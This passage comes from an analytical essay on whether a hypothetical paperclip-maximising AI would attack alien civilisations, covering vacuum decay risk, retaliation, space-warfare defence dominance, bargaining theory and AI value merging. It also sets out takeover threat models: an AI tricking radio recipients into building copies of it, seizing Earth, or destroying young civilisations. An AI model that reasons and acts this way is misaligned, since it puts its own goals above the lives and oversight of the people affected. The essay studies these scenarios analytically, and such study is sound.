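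Even the respondents who thought decay possible generally expected it to be very hard to trigger, even with the resources of a galaxy. If they are right, *N* is the number of galactic powers, not inhabited stars. The formula then gives a much smaller risk for the same *p*, and the AI has little reason to worry about a civilisation with one planet until it has grown enormously.

The formula also treats the risks as independent, but they are not, because the laws of physics allow the disaster either everywhere or nowhere. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they allow it, the risk in the example falls from 63 to about 6 per cent, and no number of systems or centuries can raise it above 10. MichaelStJules, a commenter on Stone's post, compared this to flipping a coin that may have heads on both sides. The more often it lands heads, the more likely it is to have no tails side.

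The same reasoning suggests that the universe's long survival should reassure us. Another commenter, Joseph Chu, argued that older civilisations have had billions of years to cause a disaster, yet we are still here. Stone replied that a bubble leaves no survivors, so observers will always find that none has reached them, however common bubbles are elsewhere. Our survival is therefore weaker evidence than a run of heads would be.

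*p* is also unlikely to stay constant. Civilisations that discover the danger can take precautions, and Finnveden expected advanced AIs to have plenty of time to devise them before anyone had settled many stars. But *p* might rise sharply if someone had a motive, and Stone thought the most likely motive was a wish to end suffering on an astronomical scale.

Attacking a civilisation would give it another motive to use the weapon. In the example, a single system left alone for a thousand centuries has about one chance in a million of starting a disaster. Attacking it makes the AI safer only if there is a smaller chance that the victims respond by using the weapon, or cause an accident while trying to. Hardly any plan of war could meet that standard against a civilisation that already had the means to start a disaster.

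Over a billion centuries, the same system's risk grows to 63 per cent, so an AI that cares equally about all future paperclips might accept a dangerous attack now to remove a larger danger later. Attack is also safer against a civilisation that has not yet learned how to start a disaster, because it cannot start one in response. The argument from disasters therefore supports stopping young civilisations much more strongly than going to war with Andromeda.

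### Removing the danger without destroying anyone

The danger depends on many actors being powerful and making their own decisions. Stone has since looked for ways to remove one of these conditions without killing anybody. One is to cap the matter and energy that any civilisation may own at less than the disaster requires. A single enforcer would hold more than the cap so that it could overpower anyone who broke the limit. Alternatively, the civilisations could promise to act together against whoever exceeded the cap, but then a few of them could defeat its purpose by pooling their resources.

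A less drastic method is to monitor everyone for signs of dangerous construction. In a comment on Stone's original post, Jacob Watts suggested that the monitors could instantly delete anything irrelevant they saw, and could be too weak to do anything except raise an alarm. Stone wondered whether help would arrive in time. It would not arrive in time between galaxies, because the alarm would take too long to get there. A monitor in Andromeda would need the power to stop the project on the spot, so the AI would be leaving the Andromedans alive but confined under guard.

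The philosopher Phil Torres doubted that anyone could keep order over such distances. According to the summary of his argument in Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), peace depends on a common authority, which Hobbes called Leviathan, and an interstellar one cannot be created, so colonised space would probably sink into a war of all against all. This objection is stronger against a government that has to send orders than against one that travels with the settlers. Another commenter, Buck, proposed putting AI monitors on every ship to prevent forbidden acts.

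Aliens make all of this harder. A founding civilisation can put monitors on its own ships before they leave, but it cannot do this with aliens, who may already own more than the cap allows. To enforce the rules, it would have to defeat or persuade them, and they may share none of its values or history. If it stayed at home to keep the number of actors low, others would arise anyway, and the bolder ones might make the rules without it.

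The danger would also shrink if advanced civilisations tended to reach the same moral views. Under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, we have no reason to expect the paperclip AI to share those views. But civilisations only have to agree not to destroy the universe, and the paperclip AI already agrees, because vacuum decay would destroy its paperclips. The AI that abhors staples is more worrying because, if it cared about nothing else, it might welcome a vacuum decay bubble that destroyed every staple factory at once.

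### Retaliation, blame and unseen witnesses

An AI that strikes first has to consider who might strike back. On Earth, nuclear powers have relied on mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. In *Colder Wars*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that MAD will not work in space. He thinks that weapons and warning times favour the attacker and, separately, that the victims may not know who attacked them. Investigators can trace a nuclear missile by satellite, and a smuggled bomb by the isotopes in its fallout. If a comet from a civilisation's own outer system destroys its home planet, there may be nothing to show who pushed it. An attacker could even steal a comet from a second civilisation and throw it at a third. The victims might have a fleet waiting in deep space to avenge them, but it would not know whom to attack, or would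 attack the wrong civilisation.

Korhonen thought that an unprovoked attack would be too risky for any civilisation that had a reason to make one. He set aside motives such as hatred and asked only about fear. If the neighbour can never hurt the attacker, destroying it adds nothing to the attacker's safety. If it can, the attacker has to worry about retaliation. To escape punishment the attacker must

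- find every target that matters
- hit them all hard enough
- permanently destroy the victims' ability to retaliate
- have no third party that is both able and willing to attack it in turn.

If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, and the four are independent, its chance of punishment is

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.185.

At 90 per cent it is 0.34. To lower it to 0.01, the attacker would have to be about 99.75 per cent sure of each.

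Korhonen gave several reasons why such confidence would be hard to reach. Even if the galaxy held a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. A few hidden survivors could also rebuild. Korhonen calculated that 5,000 people could become seven billion in a little over 700 years at 1 per cent growth. The correct figure is about 1,400 years, but that is still very short for an AI that plans over millions of years. The target might also be an advanced civilisation that feared its neighbours and was imitating a primitive one to see who attacked it.

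His formula probably overstates the risk, because it assumes that every failure is punished. Survivors must also know whom to punish, which is Gwern's point. If they had only a 20 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, 0.185 would fall to about 0.04. But victims can only be unsure who attacked them if there are several suspects, and each innocent suspect is a possible witness. If the Milky Way and Andromeda are the only powers around, there are no witnesses, but the victim knows who attacked. In a crowded universe, the AI might hide among the others, but it might also suffer retaliation for something they did. Gwern is right that MAD would be less reliable in space, but an attacker still wouldn't necessarily be safe.

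Korhonen's case has two further limits when the attacker is a paperclip maximiser. First, such an AI would weigh retaliation like any other possible loss. If punishment would destroy a tenth of its holdings, a 0.185 chance of punishment is an expected loss of less than 2 per cent, which the AI would accept to remove a greater danger. Second, a civilisation too weak to hurt the AI in war may still be able to cause vacuum decay one day. If Stone is right about such disasters, even the strongest AI has something to fear from weak civilisations, and Korhonen is wrong to claim that destroying them would make it no safer.

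Witnesses the AI has not detected may matter more than the ones it knows about. In *Saved by the Dark Forest*, Jebari and Asker (2024) argued that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that many more exist, and that something may be keeping them from attacking one another. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined 16 treatments of whether to strike, found that ten assume a known set of players, and proved how far their answers hold when someone else may be watching.

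In one of his examples, a neighbour is certain to keep attacking. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period if nobody attacks it, an attack by the neighbour kills it 99 per cent of the time, and its own strike succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Over three periods, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 periods if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. If the agent thinks the chance that an unseen party will act is 44.5 per cent or less, striking is still certain to be the better choice. Above that, the better choice depends on what the agent thinks the unseen party would do, such as punish a strike or protect an agent that had held back. The limit falls as the number of periods grows, to 39.8 per cent with six periods after the first and to 3.9 per cent with two hundred.

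Dam showed that facts about the target alone cannot justify striking first when there is an even chance that an unseen party will act, unless the agent knows that every other course would be fatal. This undermines the dark forest argument, which justifies attacking a stranger by the danger it poses, while assuming a universe full of other hidden hunters. It does not show that restraint is better, because the same limit applies to arguments for cooperating or doing nothing. Dam's agent also cares only about how long it survives. A paperclip maximiser would weigh the outcomes differently, but it would still have to guess who else was there.

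### Reasons for others to stop the AI

Other civilisations could fear the AI for the same reasons it might fear a newcomer, and with more justification, because a paperclip maximiser would use up their galaxies if it could. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes that people use this fear by broadcasting a warning while they still control their radio transmitters. They would warn that Earth may soon produce a hostile superintelligence, and that nobody should run any program or build any machine described in transmissions from Earth.

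The warning is meant to affect the AI's choices as well as the aliens'. An AI could spread fastest by radio, sending instructions that tricked recipients into building a copy of it. If the Andromedans had been warned, it would have to send ships. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, these would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning, giving the Andromedans time to prepare. The AI would then gain less from taking over the Earth, so it would have less reason to risk trying. Suppose the status quo is worth 60 to the AI, success 100 and failure nothing. It then needs a 60 per cent chance of success to justify the attempt. If the warning reduces the value of success to 90, it needs 67 per cent. The message would also ask aliens to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well, which would give the AI a selfish reason to spare humanity.

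The proposal includes a "reverse dark forest", which deliberately uses Korhonen's idea of the unseen witness. Civilisations would keep quiet so that a dangerous AI could never be sure it was alone, which would give it a reason to behave in case it was being watched.

Commenters objected that nobody had shown that a transmitter on Earth could send a readable message as far as Andromeda. They also argued that aliens advanced enough to receive it would probably have dealt with AI already, while the warning might give less advanced ones the idea of building an AI. The message might also attract an attack on Earth, they said, though according to the proposal, anyone able to harm us could have detected life here long ago from the Earth's atmosphere, and humanity will probably have a superintelligence of its own before anyone can respond. One commenter doubted that the warning would restrain the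 AI at all, because an AI that knew Andromeda had 280,000 years to prepare might decide to hurry.

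## Whether a war between civilisations could be won

Attacking Andromeda makes sense only if the attack would work, however much the AI fears Andromeda or wants its metal. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge considered a war between the two galaxies and concluded that a well-prepared defender would almost always survive. Defence dominance is a state of technology in which holding something takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Millidge warned that he is not a physicist, and several of his figures are wrong, but most of the argument still holds when they are corrected.

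### Lasers

The AI could surround its stars with Dyson spheres, swarms of collectors that capture most of a star's light, to power lasers. Almost nothing between the galaxies would absorb or scatter the beams. Millidge imagined the beams of many stars meeting on a spot a few hundred kilometres in radius, with a combined power of 10<sup>35</sup> watts, about the output of 260 million Suns. The Andromedans would have no warning, because they could not detect the attack before the beams arrived.

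Blowing a planet like the Earth apart against its gravity takes about 10<sup>32</sup> joules, so the beam would do it in about a millisecond, too short a time for anyone on the planet to perceive. Millidge wrote ten microseconds. Rob Wiblin said a few microseconds when he presented the analysis in a 2026 video for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, but he also gave the ratio of a thousand to one, which implies a millisecond.

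A more serious mistake concerns the size of the laser. Every beam spreads as it travels, and the radius of the spot it makes is roughly

*r* = 1.22*λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the aperture that the light leaves from. For a wavelength of one micrometre and a spot 300 kilometres in radius, *D* comes to about 10<sup>11</sup> metres, nearly two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Millidge suggested thousands of kilometres. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, caught the error but overcorrected. It calls for at least 10<sup>14</sup> metres, which would be right for a spot 300 metres in radius.

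The correction makes little difference to the war. A Dyson sphere the size of the Earth's orbit is three times as wide as the aperture needs to be. At the same total power, a laser only 5,000 kilometres wide would spread its light over a region nearly 6 million kilometres in radius, but it would still destroy a planet like the Earth in about a quarter of an hour. Another objection in the critique is that lasers on opposite sides of a galaxy cannot coordinate during a battle, since no signal travels faster than light. But the AI could set a timetable in advance, and each star's laser could focus separately.

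The AI's main difficulty is knowing where to aim. It sees Andromeda as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive, so it has to predict where each target will be after five million years. It can do this for stars and anything the Andromedans built around them, but not for an artificial habitat that changes course at random. If a habitat changes its speed by one kilometre per second, after five million years it will be about 17 light years from where the AI expected it. To be sure of hitting it, the AI would have to spread the beam over everything within that distance. The full 10<sup>35</sup> watts would then deliver about 1.3 watts per square metre, a thousandth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

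Burning the whole galaxy would not work either. The AI would have to fire for about 15 billion years, longer than the universe has existed, to boil away a metre of iron shielding everywhere across a disc 100,000 light years wide. Using a galaxy's entire starlight, which is perhaps a hundred times more powerful than Millidge's beam, would still take about 150 million years, and the habitats would keep moving between the burnt and unburnt parts.

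Millidge suggested that the defenders could also shelter behind a black hole. According to the critique, this wouldn't work because gravity bends light around a black hole and concentrates some of it on the far side. The objection seems right, but the defenders don't need the black hole if they can move.

### Projectiles near the speed of light

Unlike a beam, a projectile can correct its aim on the way. As it approaches Andromeda, it can survey the galaxy, choose a habitat and steer into it. It needs no explosive, because at 90 per cent of the speed of light each kilogram carries as much kinetic energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases.

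But a projectile always arrives after the light from its launch. If it travels at a fraction *β* of the speed of light and the defenders first see it from *L* light years away, they have

*L*(1/*β* − 1)

years to react. Millidge and Wiblin both put the warning at 250,000 years for a launch at 90 per cent of light speed. It is closer to 280,000, because the projectile takes 2.78 million years to make a trip that light makes in 2.5 million.

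| Speed, as a share of light speed | Warning if the defenders see the launch | Warning if they first see it 1,000 light years away | Energy per kilogram, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 278,000 years | 111 years | 1 |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 10 years | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 2,500 years | 1 year | 16.5 |

The AI can therefore gain surprise by using more energy. Millidge thought a competent attacker would begin by having projectiles and lasers strike together, but to do this the AI must launch the projectiles up to 278,000 years before it fires the lasers. If the Andromedans notice the launch, they will know about the war long before the first beam arrives, and the lasers will lose their greatest advantage.

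Once the defenders have found a projectile, they can deflect it with a laser instead of destroying it. The laser blinds the projectile's sensors and boils off some of its surface, and the escaping vapour pushes it sideways. Space is so empty that a projectile pushed off course will probably never hit anything. The critique's objection is that deflection would take a lot of energy, about 10<sup>20</sup> joules to move a billion-kilogram projectile aside by 100 kilometres in a little over an hour. But accelerating that projectile to 90 per cent of light speed takes about 10<sup>26</sup> joules, so even on the critique's figure, the defender uses about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

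The defenders' main problem is seeing the projectiles. An attacker would keep them cold and dark, send decoys with them, and split each projectile into many small warheads near its target. A habitat that first saw a projectile from one light hour away would have less than seven minutes to act, because the projectile would arrive so soon after the light that revealed it. The defenders would therefore need sensors far outside their galaxy, and clouds of dust that would make a fast projectile flash as it hit the grains. Millidge expected this contest to favour the defence but did not think it certain. His case is weakest here, because nobody knows how well a civilisation with perfect technology could hide a cold object.

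### Invasion fleets

Lasers and projectiles can destroy Andromeda's industry, but to get any metal the AI has to land something there, and anything that lands must first slow down. A rocket has to carry its braking fuel between the galaxies and aim its exhaust at the one it is approaching. Millidge thought the burn would last for thousands of years and be impossible to miss.

Braking usually adds far more to what a fleet must carry than Wiblin suggested when he said that the equipment for it roughly doubles the load. A rocket with an exhaust speed of a tenth of the speed of light would need about 2.5 million tonnes of ship and fuel for every tonne that it brings to rest from 90 per cent of light speed. A magnetic sail could slow a ship without fuel by dragging against the thin gas between galaxies, but the drag would also make it glow.

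The AI might accept these drawbacks, because it would not have to send an army. A single self-replicating probe that found unguarded matter could build more probes and eventually lasers, which would be much more accurate from inside the galaxy. In Millidge's scenario, the attacker uses bombardment mainly to open gaps in the defences for such probes. The defender has to find every probe while under fire, but it has a whole galaxy's industry nearby, and the invader's supplies are millions of years away.

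### What the defender gives up

These defences work only for a civilisation that has already rearranged its galaxy. Millidge's ideal defender moves the hydrogen from its stars to billions of habitats, giving each enough fuel for billions of years. The habitats change orbit at random every few thousand years. Anything that has to stay in one place, such as a power station around the central black hole, is expendable. Spare factories and weapons drift cold and unused on obscure orbits, so that the defender can replace what the first strike destroys and strike back.

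According to the critique, a scattered civilisation gives off as much waste heat as a concentrated one. An attacker could therefore tell that the galaxy was inhabited, but would still have to work out where each habitat was going.

Scattering makes a civilisation think more slowly even if no war ever comes, because the parts of a large mind have to be close together to exchange signals quickly. How much this matters depends on the final goal. Paperclips don't need to communicate, so the paperclip AI could scatter them and lose little, although it might have to plan more slowly. An AI that wanted as many minds as possible to be in conversation would lose much of what it valued if it scattered them for defence.

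### Why the paperclip AI would stay at home

Millidge inferred that a paperclip maximiser would leave its neighbours alone once each galaxy had an owner. Suppose the AI and the Andromedans each hold enough matter for 100 units of paperclips. If conquest would use up 80 of the AI's units and leave only 50 of Andromeda's, the AI would end with 70 even if it were sure to win. It would have more paperclips if it converted its own galaxy and guarded the result. Wiblin drew the same conclusion and therefore expected a universe of peaceful neighbours rather than the dark forest.

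Their conclusion may be right, but the reason they give, that the war would use up more than it could win, does not follow from Millidge's figures. The AI could fire a beam of 10<sup>35</sup> watts for a million years on the energy from fusing about 2,000 Suns' worth of hydrogen into iron. It would still have the iron, which is what it wants, and 2,000 Suns is a tiny amount compared with the many billions of stars it could win. If the AI thought that a million years of bombardment had even a one-in-a-million chance of winning half of Andromeda's matter, the energy required would not deter it.

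Retaliation might deter the AI from attacking. A one-in-a-million chance of winning half a galaxy with 100 billion stars is worth about 50,000 stars to an AI that maximises the expected number of paperclips. If the Andromedans' counter-attack would destroy more than that, the AI does better not to attack. Millidge expected even a well-prepared defender to suffer losses, perhaps large ones, under a long bombardment, and the AI would have to defend itself in the same way. So the Andromedans could keep the peace by being nearly impossible to conquer and able to do a little damage in return, even if they couldn't destroy the AI.

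### Where the defence loses its advantage

The clearest exception is a civilisation that has not yet prepared. If everyone lives on planets, or in Dyson spheres around stars, an attacker with good telescopes knows where they will be. It does not need to know a planet's exact position on its orbit. If the AI spread its 10<sup>35</sup> watts over a circle as wide as the Earth's orbit, the planet would still absorb enough energy in about 20 seconds to boil its oceans away.

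But distance gives even a young civilisation some protection. A beam that reached Earth from Andromeda today would have left 2.5 million years ago, and whoever fired it would have seen Earth as it was five million years ago. To hit humanity while it still lived on one planet, they would have had to fire at a planet that had forests but no people. Millidge thought their telescopes could see the forests. He took our survival as some evidence that nobody nearby destroys every living world they find, and Wiblin agreed. As with vacuum decay, though, only civilisations that survive can look at this evidence, so it is weaker than it seems.

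The defence also has less of an advantage within a single galaxy. If two civilisations live around stars ten light years apart, the attacker has to predict the target's movement over only 20 years. A habitat that changed its speed by one kilometre per second would miss its expected position by about four times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, rather than by 17 light years. A laser 400 kilometres wide could produce a 300-kilometre spot, and a projectile launched at 90 per cent of light speed would arrive 13 months after the light from its launch. Millidge still gave the defence a small advantage here. Gwern thought that weapons and warning times in space favour the attacker, but had home planets in mind, so the two views are compatible.

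Wars are therefore most likely while several groups are still settling the same galaxy. Whoever wins can expect to keep it, which makes winning early more valuable. Wiblin thought this land grab might take only a few million years and decide who owned what for the rest of time.

The two sides may also be very unequal. According to the critique, Millidge assumed his conclusion by assuming roughly equal galaxies. This seems too harsh, because if defence takes a hundredth of the resources that attack does, a civilisation can hold out against one with up to a hundred times its resources. Olson's latecomer, which ends up with a twenty-fifth of the first civilisation's territory, would be safe if it had time to prepare, unless its rival had better technology. The ratio holds only when neither side has anything left to invent.

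Other attackers might not care about profit. The AI that hates staples could keep bombarding indefinitely if it considered each factory destroyed worth the energy. Wiblin suggested that an attacker with such a concrete aim could often get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating, and that its campaign would be visible across the universe, which might bring in third parties.

All of this assumes that no undiscovered physics would help the attacker. If the AI could send one end of a wormhole to Andromeda inside a small probe, its supply line would no longer be millions of years long. If it could make stars explode from a distance, or trigger vacuum decay, scattering might not protect the defender. But both sides would presumably know the same physics, and some discoveries would help the defender, such as a way to detect projectiles without waiting for their light.

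### Locusts and long-run competition

How much harm the worst neighbours could do would also depend on defence dominance. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described "locusts", agents that want only to grow and use up resources as fast as possible. He contrasted them with paperclip maximisers. A rival of a paperclip maximiser can copy everything it does to gain power and then use the matter for something better. The strategy-stealing assumption is the claim that good agents can always do this.

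Copying a rival's strategy fails against locusts, agents that want to burn through resources as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, and anyone who copied them would destroy what they wanted to use. A paperclip maximiser would agree that neither side should waste galaxies like this, but a locust would refuse, because the waste is what it wants. If attack had the advantage, the locusts' neighbours would also have to match their weapons, sacrificing everything else they valued. Carlsmith thought the best futures probably require someone to prevent such agents from arising or growing, and he found the amount of control this would take frightening.

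Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in a comment that defence was perhaps 80 per cent likely to have the advantage over attack. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation. This assumes the locusts would take nearly everything if attack has the advantage and nearly nothing otherwise.

The second half of that claim is roughly right, even though locusts might expand faster. If two civilisations start at the same time and one travels at 90 per cent of light speed, a rival that is 1 per cent faster gains only about a quarter of 1 per cent of the distance between them before they meet. The 80 per cent figure is harder to assess because Greenblatt's comment includes no calculation to support it. One objection in the same discussion is that the most efficient structures may be too big to dodge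 attacks, so a civilisation could defend itself only by giving them up.

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, treated a strong defensive advantage as one of three things that could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world somewhere almost nobody would have chosen. The others are a world government and strong coordination among many actors. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

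P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Nobody governs both the Milky Way and Andromeda, so between them the first term is 1. If there were an even chance that they failed to coordinate, and if Greenblatt's 80 per cent still held in that case, the result would be 1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent.

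A defensive advantage, unlike the other two, lets a group ignore its competitors. Assadi's example is the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean. Elsewhere, farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land because farming fed more people and larger populations won the fights over territory. Farmers could not displace the Andamanese until they had ships that could reach the islands. Similarly, a civilisation might compete ruthlessly until it held a galaxy and then live by values that would have lost the competition. After tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another and make this protection permanent.

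Assadi was unsure whether technology would eventually favour defence. Even if it did, people would have to be willing to put off what they wanted until they were safe. The Andamanese also lost their protection when others built better ships, which is why Millidge's assumption that both sides have finished developing new technology is important.

### Peace without trust

If both galaxies are mature and prepared, neither needs to know whether the other is peaceful. Suppose the values in the Hobbesian trap change like this:

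| | The other waits | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 95 |
| Strike | 98 | 93 |

The victim of an attack now loses only 5 units, and the attacker loses 2 units whatever the other side does. The AI should therefore wait, whether it thinks the chance of an attack is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. It doesn't have to understand the Andromedans, believe their messages or spend five million years exchanging them. Both sides still have to devote resources to guards, and neither can safely gather its most valuable things in one place.

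A civilisation on one planet has no such protection. If it might lose everything by waiting and cannot retaliate, the stronger side can choose war without much risk. The prospect of later safety can increase the danger, because an AI that expects its neighbour to become impossible to conquer has a reason to attack while it still can.

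## Why two powerful enemies should prefer a deal to a war

A strong defence keeps the peace by ensuring that an attacker would lose more than it gained. If the AI would gain from attacking, it still has to compare war with whatever the Andromedans would offer to avoid it.

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most accounts of war explain why a government might expect to gain by fighting, but not why it fights instead of taking a settlement that would leave it better off. The lack of a common authority, which Torres thought would doom colonised space to war, does not explain that choice either. Without such an authority, nobody will stop two sides from fighting, but fighting still causes losses that a bargain would avoid.

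### The bargaining range

Suppose the matter that the AI and the Andromedans dispute is worth 1 in total. If each side has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the matter, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Each side therefore prefers any split that gives it more than 0.4. The Andromedans get more than 0.4 only if the AI gets less than 0.6, so both sides prefer any split that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. These splits are called the bargaining range.

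If the AI wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *c*, the AI's share has to lie between

*p*(1 − *c*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

The difference between these two numbers is always *c*, so the range is as wide as the damage the war would do. If one side is stronger, the range moves but does not close. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning would have to get between 0.72 and 0.92.

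In Fearon's own version, each side suffers losses from fighting, whichever side wins. At even odds, if war would mean losses of 0.05 for the AI and 0.3 for the Andromedans, a deal can give the AI any share from 0.45 to 0.8. An AI that has no citizens to mourn and can replace its machines might well have the smaller losses, and could then hold out for better terms.

The range exists even when one side would rather fight than leave things as they are. Suppose the AI holds 0.2 of the disputed matter and expects 0.4 from war, so it will attack if nothing changes. The Andromedans can raise its share to 0.4 and keep 0.6 for themselves, whereas they would expect only 0.4 from war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that in this model the side under threat does better to give way, however large the concession, because it keeps what the war would have destroyed. So premise (3) of the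 argument for attack can be true, because the AI gains by fighting, while premise (4) is false, because an agreement would gain it at least as much.

This argument requires the two sides to agree, at least roughly, on each side's chance of winning. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the matter they are fighting over. If each side thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, each expects war to yield 52 per cent of the original total, and no split gives both of them that much. Once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent, there is no split that both would prefer to war. Fearon argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement means one knows something the other doesn't.

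Real fighters often fail to find the bargain. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) pointed out that two evenly matched bull seals fighting over a harem of 100 cows could take 50 each and avoid injury. He guessed that working out the odds may be harder for a seal than fighting, or that each seal may overestimate its chances. Rivals may also settle more often than we think, and we may mainly notice the ones that don't. Superintelligent AIs should be better than seals at estimating odds, but they would also be better at hiding the information those estimates depend on.

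Some AIs, such as the one that values matter by the square of its quantity, would rather gamble than divide. Tomasik thought such agents were rare, and they could toss a coin instead of fighting. A war at even odds is worth 0.32 to that AI, but a coin toss for everything is worth 0.5, because the toss destroys none of the prize. A random draw can also settle who gets something that can't be divided. Fearon mentioned Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts.

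The loser of the toss has nothing and could still expect 0.32 from fighting, so the lottery works only if the loser cannot go back on it. Powell concluded that the underlying problem in disputes over indivisible things is that the sides can't bind themselves to a deal. A split inside the bargaining range is more stable, because once each side holds its share, neither gains by attacking as long as the odds of winning stay the same.

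### Dividing by strength

The bargaining range does not determine which split the two sides will choose. Tomasik thought that shares should roughly follow each side's chance of winning, so that an AI with a 70 per cent chance would get 70 per cent of the matter. Another rule, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If both sides value matter in proportion to its quantity, they share equally the matter that war would have destroyed. The table compares the two rules for a war that would destroy a fifth of the matter.

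| AI's chance of winning | Shares for the AI that both prefer to war | Share equal to its chance | Share if they halve the savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 90% | 0.72 to 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 0.79 to 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Neither rule depends on who deserves what. Tomasik wrote that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", and that people who think everyone should have an equal say may dislike this but cannot avoid it. He is right that power sets the limits. If the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning, no appeal to fairness will get the Andromedans half. But within those limits the Andromedans could get anything from 0.8 to 20.8 per cent of the matter, and considerations other than the odds could help determine their share.

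Bargaining can also benefit both sides even when fighting would do no damage. In Tomasik's main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them. Suppose the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning a contest for control of the future, and each side values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. If they fight, the ecologists can expect 80 and the welfarists 20. But the ecologists care more about large, majestic animals than about termites, so the welfarists can ask for changes that the ecologists hardly mind. The Nash solution gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34, given the curve of possible compromises that Tomasik assumed.

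Narrow aims leave less room for this. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser both want all the steel, and neither has any minor wishes to give up. If the paperclip AI is twice as strong as its rival, and so has a two-thirds chance of winning all the steel, it values that chance exactly as much as a guaranteed two thirds. Tomasik conceded in a footnote that such rivals gain nothing from compromise as such. They gain from peace only what the war would have destroyed, so the less destructive a war would be, the harder it is to avoid by bargaining. If it would destroy just 1 per cent of the steel, the bargaining range is only 1 per cent of the steel, and two equal AIs could fail to reach a deal if each overrated its chances by a little more than half a percentage point.

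Even AIs with narrow aims can trade if they need different things. One that makes paperclips needs planets with iron and carbon, while one that runs simulations of happy minds needs starlight, so each can give up what it needs less. An AI can also get better terms by being useful to its rival. Tomasik imagined a staple designed with room for paperclips inside. The staple AI could offer to put paperclips in its staples in exchange for more than its one-third share of the steel.

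The simplest way to divide space is to draw a border, and two galaxies already have one. Tomasik thought that factions on a single planet should divide the universe before anyone launches a self-replicating probe, with each faction getting a part to expand into. Two civilisations that begin in different galaxies cannot plan together so early, because Olson's race for unclaimed space will have been under way for five million years by the time they have exchanged a proposal and a reply.

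### Merging aims

Two AIs could also settle by merging their aims. If one wants red paperclips and the other wants blue ones, they could both rewrite themselves to pursue an agreed mix instead of drawing a border. LessWrong's *values handshakes* uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a paperclip AI from Earth meets a thumbtack AI from Andromeda. If both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could both replace their programs with a jointly designed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

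A merger removes the reasons for a later quarrel. If the two sides divide territory instead, each has to guard the border, and a side that grows stronger has reason to demand better terms. After a merger, the machines in Andromeda aim for the same mix of paperclips as the machines in the Milky Way, so they would have nothing to demand even if they became ten times as strong.

Alexander also thought that merged AIs would use their resources better. Suppose the Milky Way has enough raw material for 50 units of red paperclips or 100 of blue, and Andromeda has enough for 100 of red or 50 of blue. If the red AI holds the Milky Way and the blue AI holds Andromeda, each working alone makes 50 units of its own colour. A merged AI would make 100 of each. The two could get the same result by trade, with each making the other's colour. They wouldn't have to ship anything, because neither cares where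 its paperclips are. But each would have to rely on a distant partner to keep making something the partner didn't want, a problem the merged AI would avoid because it would want both colours.

Alexander thinks merged AIs would also have the advantage of presenting a united front to any third party. This advantage is smaller between galaxies, because help from Andromeda would take at least 2.5 million years to reach the Milky Way.

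The AIs would have to write down the mix carefully. The obvious formula is a weighted sum, such as 0.6 for every red paperclip and 0.4 for every blue one. But if the same metal can make either colour, a maximiser with this goal makes only red, because each red paperclip adds more. With equal weights, it doesn't care which it makes. Tomasik's essay has this problem too. It adds up the goals of a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser with weights of two to one, and concludes that a third of the resources would go to staples, but an AI that maximised this sum would make no staples at all. One formula that does work is

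0.6 ln *R* + 0.4 ln *B*,

where *R* and *B* are the numbers of red and blue paperclips. It is highest when 60 per cent of the metal goes to red, because each further paperclip of one colour adds less than the one before.

### Whether merging would be easy for AIs

Companies face a similar choice between trading and merging. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) observed that companies that trade have to bargain, enforce their contracts and cope with not knowing what the other side knows. Merging avoids some of these problems, but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the larger company works in its owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies. This is plausible, because a merged AI could give all its parts the same goal, which no company can do with its employees.

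Dai later used this idea in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* to reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson hoped that robots far more capable than people would respect human property if they relied on the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws for this. A peace between the paperclip AI and a powerful neighbour might therefore not protect a weaker civilisation that had no part in it.

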